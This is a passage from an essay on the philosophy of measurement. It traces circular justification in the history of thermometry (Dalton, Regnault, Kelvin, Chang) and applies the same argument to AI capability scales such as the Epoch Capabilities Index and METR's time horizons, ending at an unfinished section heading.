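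There was also an experimental argument for gases. Dalton and the French chemist Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac had each found that all gases expand by the same fraction over the same change in temperature, and many people inferred that gases must expand evenly. Chang replies that even if a gas's volume depends on temperature alone, the relationship may not be linear. Dalton accepted that all gases behave alike but held that their expansion followed a curve, described by the rule of equal ratios that Mach later discussed.

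Dalton defended that curve on the grounds that it made other laws simple. On his scale, pure liquids expand as the square of the temperature above their freezing point or point of greatest density, the pressure of steam grows by the same ratio with each equal rise in temperature, and a cooling body loses heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than its surroundings. He called the agreement of so many laws "almost sufficient to establish" the scale. The scale also moved the freezing point of mercury from about −40 to −175 °F. Physicists did not keep it, so simple laws that fit together can mislead a careful experimenter.

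The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even with a correct theory, scientists could not have chosen between thermometers without circularity, because they would have had to choose one before they could apply the theory to a particular bath.

### Regnault's comparability test

Regnault, who published his results in 1847, tested thermometers without trying to work out the real temperature of anything. He required only that all thermometers of the same type give the same reading in the same circumstances, which they must do if the type is accurate. Chang, following Regnault, calls this comparability, and an experimenter can check it by putting two such thermometers in one bath.

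Mercury thermometers failed. Regnault used several kinds of glass and made the instruments agree at 0 and 100 °C. Above 100 they drifted apart. The table shows how many degrees each one read above or below an air thermometer, in baths where the air thermometer stood at 150 to 350 °C:

| Glass around the mercury | 150 °C | 200 °C | 250 °C | 300 °C | 350 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | +0.40 | +1.25 | +3.00 | +5.72 | +10.50 |
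| Ordinary glass | −0.20 | −0.30 | +0.05 | +1.08 | +4.00 |
| Green glass | +0.30 | +0.80 | +1.85 | – | – |
| Swedish glass | +0.15 | +0.50 | +1.44 | – | – |

In the hottest bath, the mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 degrees, 6.5 degrees higher than the one made of ordinary glass, which read 354.0. They differed because the bulb expands along with the mercury, and each kind of glass expands differently. Marking the tubes at 0 and 100 makes the thermometers agree only at those two points.

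Regnault tested air thermometers by varying the density of the air. He kept the air at a fixed volume and used its pressure to indicate temperature. At 0 °C, the pressure was 762.75 millimetres of mercury in one thermometer and 583.07 in the other, which held thinner air. In the hottest bath, the pressures rose to 1696.86 and 1296.72, or 2.225 and 2.224 times their values at 0 °C. Regnault converted these into readings of 339.68 and 339.39 °C. That gap of 0.29 degrees was the largest in the series, and in two of the baths between 200 and 240 °C the thermometers agreed to within 0.04 degrees. If air's response to heat depended on its density, the readings should have diverged as those of the mercury thermometers did.

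Gases in general were less consistent. Regnault compared air with a second gas, almost certainly sulphur dioxide, which chemists then called sulphurous acid. NYU's notes label it sulphuric acid, but that is a liquid at 0 °C, where the comparison began. The two thermometers agreed at 97.56 °C, but the gap then grew steadily until, in the hottest bath, the air thermometer read 320.68 °C and the other 317.73 °C. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100 °C. He had shown that air was more consistent than its rivals but, as Granados Mateo (2026) stresses in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, not that it was correct.

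### The principle of single value

Readings of 360.5 and 354.0 in the same bath are evidence against mercury thermometers only if the bath cannot have both temperatures. Chang calls this assumption the principle of single value, which says that a real physical property has at most one definite value in a given situation. Reichenbach's demand for uniqueness rested on much the same idea.

Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify the principle. Saying that a bath has two temperatures is not a contradiction, and experience cannot establish that it has only one, because whenever two thermometers disagree we blame the thermometers. In his view, we do this because we cannot accept as real anything that breaks the principle. He allows that the principle could still be false, and thinks scientists should state such principles openly and try to improve them.

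The worry that there is no single value to measure is hard to take seriously for temperature, but it is more serious for the reasoning benchmark. Its designers could copy Regnault by writing a second set of puzzles by the same method and giving both sets to the same models. If a model passed 80% of one set and 55% of the other, they would know that something was wrong without knowing how well any model reasons. But they might blame the puzzles when the mistake was assuming that the model has a single level of reasoning ability. A model that solves a problem in one wording and fails it in another may not have one.

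### Minimalist overdetermination

De Luc and Regnault both used what Chang calls overdetermination. An experimenter relies on certain assumptions to determine the value of a quantity in more than one way, then checks whether the results match. The assumptions gain support if the results match and lose it if they don't. De Luc calculated one value and read the other from a mercury thermometer, while Regnault took his values from two thermometers.

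The difference is in how much each man had to assume. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment can never refute a single hypothesis, only a group of them. When De Luc's mercury thermometer read 38.6 instead of 40, the cause could have been the mercury, the specific heat of water or heat lost from the vessel. De Luc blamed the mercury. But mercury and air thermometers agree well between 0 and 100, so if the air thermometer is right, most of the gap had another cause, most likely lost heat.

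Regnault's method is minimalist, in Chang's term, because it avoids every extra hypothesis about unobservable things. It needs no theory of caloric and no values for specific heats. It does assume that two bulbs in the same bath are equally hot, which is a claim about heat, but stirring the bath and swapping the bulbs' positions would test that assumption. When mercury thermometers fail Regnault's test, little besides the thermometers themselves could explain the failure.

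### The mercury inside the air thermometer

Regnault's own apparatus used mercury thermometers, the kind of instrument he had rejected. The air in the bulb was at the temperature of the bath, but the air in the thin tubes connecting the bulb to the pressure gauge was cooler. To correct for this difference, he had to know the temperature of the air in the tubes, which he measured with the mercury thermometers.

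Chang offers four reasons why this was legitimate. The tubes held little air, so a mistake about its temperature made little difference. The tubes were not very hot, and mercury thermometers go badly wrong only at high temperatures. Between 0 and 100 °C, and a little above, mercury and air thermometers agree. Fourth, Regnault was testing whether the final readings matched, and he could do that without justifying how he obtained them.

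Errors in the mercury thermometer mattered little, mainly because the tubes held so little air. Suppose that the tubes had a hundredth of the bulb's volume and that the mercury thermometer was out by half a degree. A reading near 340 °C would then shift by about 0.02 of a degree at most, far less than the 0.29 that separated the two air thermometers. Agreement between the final readings is weaker evidence than it seems. If two air thermometers have the same shape, a mistake about the tubes shifts both by about the same amount, whatever the density of the air, so they would still agree and the test could not reveal the mistake. Regnault could rely on mercury here because he had reason to think the error was tiny, and part of that reason came from comparing mercury with air.

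### What comparability leaves open

Thermometers that agree with one another may all be wrong in the same way. Regnault's two air thermometers agreed because the pressure rose by nearly the same ratio in both, 2.225 and 2.224. He converted these ratios to degrees linearly. If he had used Dalton's rule of equal ratios, both would have read roughly 260 °C instead of 340 °C and agreed just as well. The test shows that some function f relating pressure to temperature holds for air at different densities, and no one could say the same of mercury in different kinds of glass. It doesn't show what shape f has, so Chang's last step, that the form of f can't be tested empirically, still holds on that point.

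Passing the test in one range is also weak evidence that a thermometer will pass in the next. Mercury in ordinary glass stays within about 0.3 degrees of the air thermometer up to 250 °C, but the two are four degrees apart by 350 °C. Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, describes this as a general difficulty with extending a scale. A new instrument can match an old one wherever both work and still be wrong beyond the old one's range. The two may not even measure the same quantity, though experimenters usually have to assume that they do.

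The test also might not produce a winner. Chang says that minimalism makes us surer of a verdict when there is one, but cannot guarantee one. Every type of thermometer might have failed, or two types might have passed and still disagreed with each other. If sulphur dioxide thermometers of different densities had matched one another as closely as the air ones did, Regnault would have had two consistent types of thermometer that differed by three degrees at 320 °C, and comparability would have given him no reason to prefer air.

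Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods rest on different assumptions. Isaac gives the example of Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin estimated it from the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Robert Millikan got a similar value by measuring the charge on the electron with falling oil drops. A mistake in the theory of jittering particles would not have shifted Millikan's value in the same way. Regnault's air thermometers all rely on the same assumption about air, so their agreement gives that assumption much less support.

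The testing is also never complete. Regnault varied the density of the air and the type of glass, but an experimenter can always think of something else to vary. Granados Mateo concludes that someone has to judge when the agreement is good enough to build on, and that a trained experimenter's judgement need not be arbitrary.

The air thermometer later got another kind of support. William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, his experiments with James Joule established that Regnault's air thermometers agree with that scale in practice. Regnault could not have used this check in 1847, because the theory was not ready and the experiments themselves required thermometers.

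## Iteration and coherence: whether a circular justification can be a good one

In the 1850s, Kelvin and Joule measured how far an air thermometer departs from the absolute scale of temperature. They pushed gases through a narrow opening and recorded how much the gases cooled, so they used thermometers to find out how to correct thermometers.

Chang thinks that measurement usually improves through a process he calls epistemic iteration. People adopt a standard that they know may be faulty, investigate with it, and use what they learn to correct it. Each stage of knowledge builds on the previous one and improves on it in some respect that people care about, such as precision or consistency. Chang explains in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* that he arrived at the idea when he could see no way around the problem of nomic measurement.

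The instrument maker Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit faced a problem that shows how iteration works on a small scale. He wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of hot and cold liquids, but the vessel's own temperature affected the result. To avoid this, the vessel had to start at the temperature of the mixture, which he was trying to find. Chang's solution, as NYU's notes describe it, is to start with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two liquids, measure the mixture, then repeat the experiment with the vessel at the measured temperature.

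Suppose that liquids at 0 and 100 degrees would reach 40 degrees when mixed if the vessel had no effect, and that the vessel accounts for a tenth of the total heat capacity. If the vessel starts at 50, the mixture comes to 41. If it starts at 41, the mixture comes to 40.1, and starting at 40.1 gives 40.01. Three rounds reduce the error in the first guess from ten degrees to a hundredth of a degree.

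### From sensation to absolute temperature

People first judged heat by touch. At first, their only reason to think that the liquid in a glass tube indicated heat was that it rose in places that felt warm and fell in places that felt cold. But they later came to trust this instrument, the thermoscope, more than touch.

Chang explains why with an old experiment. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold for a while, then put both in a lukewarm bucket, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermoscope gives one reading. We don't need to trust the thermoscope to see that something is wrong with touch, because the same water feels both cold and warm. The thermoscope's readings also agreed with most of what people knew by touch, such as that boiling water is hotter than ice. If they had disagreed with touch everywhere, nobody would have connected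 the thermoscope with heat. Now, if someone shivers while the thermoscope's reading stays the same, she concludes that she has a fever rather than that the room has cooled.

Numerical thermometers kept the thermoscope's ordering of temperatures and added the size of the differences between them. Chang calls this enrichment, in which people refine a system without giving up any of it. He contrasts it with self-correction, in which people use a system to find errors in it. Numbers also made self-correction easier because, as Isaac points out, they let people compare readings from different instruments. Regnault came to trust air thermometers over mercury ones by making such comparisons.

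Kelvin based his absolute scale on an ideal engine described by the French engineer Sadi Carnot, which does work as it takes in heat at a hot place and gives out heat at a cold one. In 1848 Kelvin proposed that a unit of heat descending by one degree should always produce the same amount of work. On this scale, an air thermometer reading of 200 corresponded to about 180. But Carnot's theory assumed that all the heat entering the engine comes out again, and Joule convinced Kelvin that the engine turns some of it into work.

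Kelvin's 1854 definition makes the ratio of two temperatures equal to the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. An ideal engine running between boiling water and melting ice gives out about 73 units of heat for every 100 it takes in, so the two temperatures are in the ratio 100 to 73, or about 373 to 273 kelvins.

Joule and Kelvin's figures put the air thermometer 0.04 of a degree too high at 40 °C and 0.41 too low at 300 °C. The agreement is close partly because Kelvin chose the new definition after noticing that it would nearly match the air thermometer. But the match also depended on how air behaves, which he could not control, and a simple rule about ideal engines might have matched the expansion of air at only some temperatures.

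Nobody can build an ideal engine, so in practice people measured absolute temperature by correcting gas thermometers. According to NYU's notes, the physicists Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier did this in 1887 with the equation pv = (1 − φ)RT, where p is the gas's pressure, v its volume, R a constant and T the absolute temperature. The correction φ is a small number, but working it out requires T:

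φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³

Here p₀ is a standard pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. Joule and Kelvin first used the uncorrected air thermometer reading in place of T, worked out φ, and corrected the reading. They could then have repeated the calculation with the corrected value, but they stopped after one correction. At 300 °C, an error of 0.4 of a degree in T changes φ by only about 0.2%, so the second correction is hundreds of times smaller than the first. Strictly, they needed to show that the corrections keep shrinking and that thermometers filled with different gases end up at the same values. The second requirement is more demanding, because corrections to a single thermometer can shrink towards a wrong value.

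Iteration does not always succeed. Chang considers alchemy's search for gold and eternal life a dead end. Psychiatrists invited him to speak because the categories in their diagnostic manual changed with each edition and they saw no sign of stability. He says that successful iteration converges, which gives people something stable to build on, but he doesn't claim that it converges on the truth.

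### The coherentist argument

Foundationalists hold that some beliefs justify themselves and support all the others. Coherentists hold that no belief justifies itself, and that beliefs are justified by how well they support one another. The philosopher Eran Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, describes most recent work in his field as coherentist. The usual argument for this position, which Jalloh discusses in detail, goes roughly as follows:

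1. We should trust a reading only if we have reason to trust the instrument.
2. That reason depends on other measurements, either directly or through a theory that people have tested by measuring.
3. The same question arises about those other measurements, and the series cannot go on forever.
4. No measurement in the series justifies itself.
5. We do have good reason to trust some measurements, as the success of science shows.
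6. That reason must therefore come from the way measurements and theories support one another.

A foundationalist would dispute premise 4. Touch is a poor candidate for a measurement that justifies itself, as the three buckets show. Operationalists could make a thermometer right by definition, but that would not be evidence that it is accurate.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument shows only by elimination that coherence must be what justifies our measurements, if anything does. It does not explain why coherent readings are likely to be right. Chang partly avoids this question because he values coherentism more as an account of progress than of justification. He has compared iteration to a spiral, in which people return to their starting point at a higher level.

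Jalloh replies that this only postpones the problem, because a series of historical stages leads to the same regress as a series of instruments. Once people use a new thermometer to correct the old one, they can no longer judge the new one by its agreement with the old. He concludes that the instruments and theories in use at any given time support one another in a real circle.

### When everything agrees and is wrong

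The main objection to coherentism is that a set of instruments can agree with one another and all be wrong. Suppose the experimenter with the mixing vessel has a thermometer that always reads two degrees high. Her results will still converge, but to 42 instead of 40. Repeating the experiment removes the error that came from her first guess about the vessel, but not the thermometer's error, because she uses the same thermometer every time.

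Using several kinds of instrument helps, but they can still share an error. NYU's notes describe how the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured extreme cold in 1837 with a thermocouple, which indicates temperature by the electric current across a junction of two metals. He showed that it agreed with an air thermometer. The thermocouple put the freezing point of mercury at −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers all came within half a degree of that. Chang calls this an impressive "consistent ring" of methods. The modern figure is −38.8 °C, so all seven instruments probably read more than a degree too low. Their agreement was good evidence that mercury freezes somewhere near −40 °C, but it made the result look more exact than it was.

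Jalloh, drawing on later work by Tal, argues that the difficulty arises even when we compare two instruments. We have to assume that both measure the same quantity, correct each for its errors, and check that the corrected results agree. But we find the errors partly by looking at where the instruments disagree, and then count their agreement after correction as evidence that they measure the same quantity. Because each step relies on the other two, doubt about any one extends to the others.

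Jalloh therefore accepts a circle only if something outside it supports some part of it. His example is dimensional analysis, which checks that both sides of an equation have the same dimensions. A column of mercury indicates pressure through the formula P = hρg, where h is height, ρ is density and g is gravitational acceleration. If hρg did not have the dimensions of pressure, the formula would be wrong, however the gauge worked. Passing the check doesn't prove the formula correct, since different quantities, such as energy and torque, can have the same dimensions. Jalloh adds that sciences without a system of dimensions need some other kind of outside support. Research on AI capability needs it too, because nobody has worked out the dimensions of reasoning.

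### Breaking a circle with another instrument

Franklin's thermometer example shows how this can work. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether brass expands when heated. A constant-volume gas thermometer measures temperature by the pressure of a gas that cannot expand. If she puts it and a mercury thermometer in the same series of baths, and the mercury stands higher whenever the gas pressure is higher, she can use the mercury thermometer to test the brass. She has assumed that the pressure of a confined gas rises with temperature, but not that anything expands.

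This method removes one doubt at a time. Every thermometer relies on some law about how matter responds to heat, such as the expansion of a liquid, the pressure of a gas or the electrical resistance of a wire. If a critic doubts all these laws at once, no trusted thermometer is left to check the others against. But the critic then has to explain why instruments that rely on such different laws rank the same baths in the same order and show nearly the same temperature differences between them. This agreement makes the general doubt much harder to take seriously than a doubt about mercury, though it does not refute it. A young field is more exposed to general doubt because it may have only one kind of instrument.

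People building a new instrument often have an older one to check it against. When scientists built the first electron microscopes, they made sure the images matched those from the best optical microscopes, then used the new microscopes to look at details that no optical microscope could show. But the first instrument built to detect something has no predecessor. The sociologist Harry Collins described this problem in *Changing Order* (1985) and called it the experimenters' regress. Jalloh treats it as another aspect of the circularity in the problem of nomic measurement.

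Collins's main case was the search for gravitational waves. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars were vibrating as gravitational waves passed through them. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. We need to know whether a detector gives the right result to know whether it works. The right result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the earth, and we need a working detector to find that out. Collins argued that experiments alone could not settle the dispute, and that physicists settled it partly by judging one another's competence.

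Franklin replied that the physicists had evidence that did not depend on whether the waves existed. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors, and their method of analysis detected these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves might differ from the test pulses. The critics then applied his method to their own data and still found nothing. They also discovered that he had reported simultaneous signals from two detectors when the recordings he compared were four hours apart because of a mix-up over time zones.

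The test pulses break the regress only if they are similar enough to real waves. That is an assumption, but a much narrower one than assuming that a detector works, and the critics found a way to test their result without it. Franklin's reply therefore seems right about this case, although other cases may lack a suitable test signal. The gravitational waves that physicists first detected in 2015 were far too weak for Weber's bars to have registered.

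### Coordinated Universal Time

Coordinated Universal Time, the world's civil time standard, relies on a circular calculation. Isaac summarises Tal's account of how it works. A second is defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular transition in a caesium atom at absolute zero. Nobody can cool an atom to absolute zero, so physicists use a model of the atom and the clock to calculate a correction. The caesium clocks they use are too complex to run continuously, so laboratories use them to calibrate ordinary atomic clocks. Metrologists later calculate the official time as a weighted average of these ordinary clocks. A clock gets more weight if it has agreed well with earlier values of the average, which it helped to produce.

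A crude version of this rule could go badly wrong. Suppose clocks A and B each gain five microseconds a day because of a warm room, while clock C keeps perfect time. The simple average gains about 3.3 microseconds a day. A and B are closer to this average than C is, so if we weight each clock by the inverse square of its distance from the average, the next average gains about 4.4 microseconds. After a few more rounds, C has almost no weight, and the average settles at the wrong rate, gaining about five microseconds a day.

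Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016) reject the idea that a good clock is one that agrees with other clocks. They ask how the judges of a competition could recognise a clock that was better than every existing standard, and answer that the judges should look for independence between the clock and its environment. In their example, clocks A and B agree with each other but not with clock C. Cooling the room would slow A and B but not C, which would be a reason to trust C despite the disagreement. Metrologists also check Coordinated Universal Time against caesium rather than relying only on agreement among clocks.

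Tal concludes that the stability of the time standard is real empirical knowledge, but it is first of all knowledge about how the clocks behave. He thinks it is a mistake to try to divide this stability into human and natural contributions.

### Does agreement tell us about the world?

Chang and van Fraassen draw an anti-realist conclusion from such cases. Chang argues that even if truth is the ultimate aim of science, we can't use it to judge progress, because we have no way to check how close we are to it. We can only judge whether a new practice is more precise, simpler or better at explaining things. Van Fraassen says that to compare a temperature scale with nature, we would need a god-like view of nature, theory and measurement independently of one another.

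Isaac accepts that measurement involves these circles but thinks it can still reveal facts that do not depend on us. His argument relies on two features of successful measurement: methods with different theoretical assumptions converge on the same value, and that value becomes more precise.

Isaac's main example is the agreement between Perrin's and Millikan's values for Avogadro's number. The jittering that gave Perrin his evidence was only a nuisance in Millikan's oil-drop work. Dividing the charge on a mole of electrons, about 96,485 coulombs, by the charge on one electron, about 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, gives 6.022 × 10²³. Physicists also got similar values from the glow of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. All these methods assume that matter is made of particles, so Isaac does not count their agreement as evidence for that, but none of them assumes how many particles a mole contains.

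Early measurements by a single method gave two or three significant figures, and different methods often agreed only on the order of magnitude. Millikan had four figures by 1911, and by 2014 physicists had at least nine. In 2019 metrologists fixed the number by definition, which they could do without disrupting anything only because the measurements had already converged.

Isaac argues that people cannot produce this kind of agreement by adjusting their concepts. If a guinea pig turns out to be unlike other rodents, biologists can redraw the category to keep it in or leave it out. But the distance between two numbers is settled before anyone measures with them, so redefining words cannot bring 6.0 and 6.8 closer together. Repeated measurements can converge only if nature is stable at the point people are measuring. His view, which he calls fixed-point realism, holds that successful measurement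 reveals stable points in the world and the distances between them, and that these survive even if our theories about them change completely.

The argument from convergence is strong, but precision adds less than Isaac suggests. Millikan's best-known result for the electron's charge, from 1913, was given to four figures but was about 0.6% too low because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. Physicists discovered the error by measuring crystals with X-rays, a method that doesn't depend on the viscosity of air. Measuring more oil drops would have made his result more precise without correcting it.

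Isaac's claim about distances also goes further than his evidence for temperature. Water boils and mercury freezes at stable points whether we use Galileo's rule or Dalton's, but the relative distances between such points depend on which rule we choose. Counting particles involves no such choice of rule. Isaac also excludes scales that only put things in order, so his argument does not apply directly to benchmark scores if they only rank models.

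The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to. Tal notes that recent coherentists, unlike the conventionalists, emphasise how much experiments limit the choice of a standard. Both sides can therefore agree that some circular justifications deserve more trust than others, even if they disagree about whether that trust amounts to belief in a true value.

### Conditions for a harmless circle

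These cases suggest five conditions under which a circular justification does little harm. A justification that fails condition 1 gives no support. Conditions 2 to 5 are matters of degree, and few circular justifications in the history of thermometry met all four from the start.

1. **The agreement could have failed.** Thermometers that someone has marked at 0 and 100 have to agree at those points. Nothing forced Regnault's mercury thermometers to agree at 350 °C, and they did not.
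2. **The methods rest on different assumptions.** A single mistake should not shift all the results in the same direction. The measurements of Avogadro's number largely meet this condition, but two clocks that run fast in the same warm room do not.
3. **The circular step makes little difference to the result, and less each time people repeat it.** Callendar and Le Chatelier needed the temperature to calculate their correction, but a small error in it barely changed the answer.
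4. **Something outside the circle supports part of it.** Weber's critics knew the energy of their test pulses without knowing whether gravitational waves existed. Such support can be fallible and need not cover the whole circle.
5. **The new measure keeps the best-supported judgements of the old one, and people can explain the ones it overturns.** A thermoscope still ranks boiling water above ice. Where it contradicts our hands in the lukewarm bucket, the explanation is that one hand has just been in hot water and the other in cold.

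## From score to capability: the assumed link in AI scales

A benchmark can rank models much as a thermoscope ranks baths, but many questions about AI need more than a ranking. To say whether progress is speeding up, we have to compare one year's gain with the next, so we need a scale on which equal steps stand for equal gains. Chang's argument about thermometers applies to any such scale:

1. We want to measure a quantity X, the capability of a model.
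2. We cannot observe capability directly, so we infer it from Y, the model's score on a benchmark.
3. The inference needs a rule that gives X as a function of Y, or X = f(Y).
4. We cannot discover or test the form of f by experiment, because we would have to know the models' capabilities as well as their scores.

The link function is the assumed curve that connects scores to capability. Researchers choose it, just as the instrument maker chose to divide her tubes into equal parts.

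Step 3 also assumes that only capability affects the score. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists other factors that can affect it, including the benchmark version, the prompt, the computing budget and the grader. These factors matter as the glass around the mercury mattered to Regnault. Evaluators can hold them fixed, but doing so does not reveal the shape of f.

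### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on a single scale of capability. It uses the method by which Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks. The method rests on one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The link function σ is the logistic curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark scores 73% and a model two units above it scores 88%. If α is 2, a model one unit above already scores 88%, so the benchmark separates models more sharply but over a narrower range of capability.

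Ho and colleagues estimated the difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores across 179 models, about a fifth of the scores they would have had if every model had taken every benchmark. They started with every C and D at 0 and every α at 1, then had a computer adjust all these values together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Two models with no benchmark in common can be linked through a third model that shares one with each.

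The fit is circular in one sense, because a benchmark counts as hard when capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable when it does well on hard benchmarks. This circularity is harmless if the equations relating scores to capability and difficulty are correct, because both can then be estimated together, as in solving simultaneous equations.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. If we add 5 to every C and D, or double them all and halve every α, each predicted score stays the same. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

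These two reference models are like the melting and boiling points of water on a thermometer. They fix the scale at two points, but every other model's position depends on the link function. These reference points are also less stable than those of a thermometer, because Epoch says it may revisit them. A model's value can also change without new tests of that model, because Epoch refits everything when new results arrive.

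### Three scores and three curves

Suppose three models score 50%, 88.1% and 98.2% on one benchmark. To find the gaps in capability between them, we have to invert a curve that maps capability to score. The table shows the result for three curves statisticians commonly use, with α set to 1.

| Assumed curve | Weakest to middle model | Middle to strongest model | Second gap as a share of the first |
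|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Probit | 1.18 | 0.92 | 78% |
| Complementary log-log | 1.12 | 0.64 | 57% |

The units differ from row to row, so only the last column can be compared across rows. If these models came out a year apart, progress would be steady on the logistic curve and slowing on the other two.

Each curve corresponds to a reasonable idea of how a model passes tasks. On the logistic curve, equal gains in capability multiply the odds of passing by the same factor. The three models' odds are 1:1, about 7.4:1 and about 55:1. The probit curve suits a model whose performance is normally distributed across tasks and that passes a task when its performance exceeds a threshold. The complementary log-log curve suits a model that tries many independent ideas and passes if at least one works. Capability is then the logarithm of the average number of ideas that work,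 which is 0.69 for the weakest model, 2.13 for the middle one and 4.02 for the strongest.

All three curves reproduce the three scores exactly, as would any other curve that rises steadily from 0 to 100%. Testing more models on the same benchmark does not help identify the right curve, because each new model adds another unknown capability along with its score.

The choice of link also matters for real benchmarks. Costa compared the gaps between six models on MMLU with the gaps between the same models on MMLU-Pro. A slope of 1 would mean that the gaps are the same size. The slope was 0.98 with a logistic link and 1.04 with a probit link, but 1.31 with the raw percentages and 1.98 with their logarithms. Whether MMLU-Pro spreads models further apart therefore depends on the link. Logistic and probit links suit scores that must lie between 0 and 100%, but Costa notes that this does not make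 either one correct. Six models is also a very small sample, and even with the logistic link, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.79 to 1.16.

### What overlapping benchmarks add

Suppose the same three models take a harder benchmark and score 11.9%, 50% and 88.1%. The logistic curve again gives two gaps of 2.0, so the two benchmarks agree. The probit curve gives two gaps of 1.18 on the harder benchmark, although it gave 1.18 and 0.92 on the easier one. Changing a benchmark's slope multiplies both gaps by the same factor, so no choice of slopes can make the probit gaps agree. If the scores are exact, we can reject the probit curve.

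This seems to avoid step 4, because we have tested the form of f without knowing how capable any model is. Regnault did something similar when he checked thermometers against each other instead of against the true temperature.

The conflict disappears if we drop the assumption that both benchmarks follow the same curve apart from their difficulty and slope. We could keep the probit curve for the harder benchmark and give the easier one a curve that levels off more gradually at the top. We could also replace the logistic capabilities of 0, 2 and 4 with 1, 7.4 and 54.6 (e⁰, e² and e⁴) and adjust both benchmarks' curves to match. Every predicted score would stay the same, but the two sets of capabilities would have only the order of the models in common.

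Thermometer makers could not have assumed a common curve, because Dulong and Petit found that different substances expand differently. Benchmarks are not obviously any more alike. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, asks why tests of chess puzzles, science questions and long coding tasks should all relate to general capability in the same way. He adds that some benchmarks look more S-shaped than others on Epoch's plots. Researchers can correct for departures from a common curve that have known causes, such as lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions or errors in the answer key.

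The existing data do not settle which common curve to use. Ho and colleagues repeated their fit with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100% instead of a logistic curve. The line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, but another measure of fit slightly favoured the logistic curve. On the straight line, our three models would be 38.1 and 10.1 points apart, so the second gap would be about a quarter of the first.

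The real index is less sensitive to the choice of curve than this example. The logistic curve is almost straight between about 20% and 80%, so the choice matters mostly for scores near the ends. A model that scores 98% on one benchmark may score 60% on a harder one, and the harder one does more to determine its position on the index. The choice matters most for the newest benchmarks, because most models still score close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

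The gaps also depend on what counts as one benchmark. Ho and colleagues fit average scores rather than answers to individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing any model's answers.

### How METR computes time horizons

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures progress in hours. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

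chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes people, and β measures how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

If a model has a time horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6 per doubling of task length, the model has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, 65% for a half-hour task and 35% for a two-hour task. Its chance reaches 80% only for tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

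METR's equation has the same form as Epoch's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. But Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores, while METR measures it by timing people. This is an advantage because it gives the numbers a meaning outside the fit, since two hours of work is twice as long as one hour whatever the link function.

The timings depend on who does the tasks. Lewis notes that METR's engineers were about ten times faster on tasks from METR's own code than the people hired for timing. If METR had timed people who took twice as long on every task, every time horizon would double, but the ratios between models would stay the same. The ratios would change if the slower people fell further behind on harder tasks.

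The shape of the curve also affects the result. Lewis describes how editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its time horizon by about a quarter, even though the edited results are better. This happens because a single symmetrical curve has to fit both short and long tasks. Failures on short tasks flatten the curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length.

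Revising the tasks can also change the intervals. Costa compared seven models that had time horizons from two versions of METR's test. Models one doubling apart on the old version were about 1.2 doublings apart on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39.

### Two pictures of progress

On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, in roughly a straight line. Time horizons have grown exponentially, so a graph of them in hours curves steeply upwards and makes progress look explosive rather than steady.

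The data behind the two measures do not conflict. The measures rise together closely enough for Ho and colleagues to convert a capability score C into a time horizon h with the formula h = exp(3.69C − 4.58). Adding 0.55 to C multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, so linear growth in C corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. Epoch gives the same relation in its own units, with a gain of 5 points roughly matching a doubling of the time horizon at the index's launch.

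For example, suppose a model at 130 on the index has a time horizon of 10 minutes, and models at 135, 140, 145 and 150 have horizons of 20, 40, 80 and 160 minutes. The four steps between these models are equal on the index, but in minutes the last step is larger than the other three combined. Both scales fit the scores equally well, so we cannot use the scores to determine which scale represents capability correctly.

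### Whether only the order is secure

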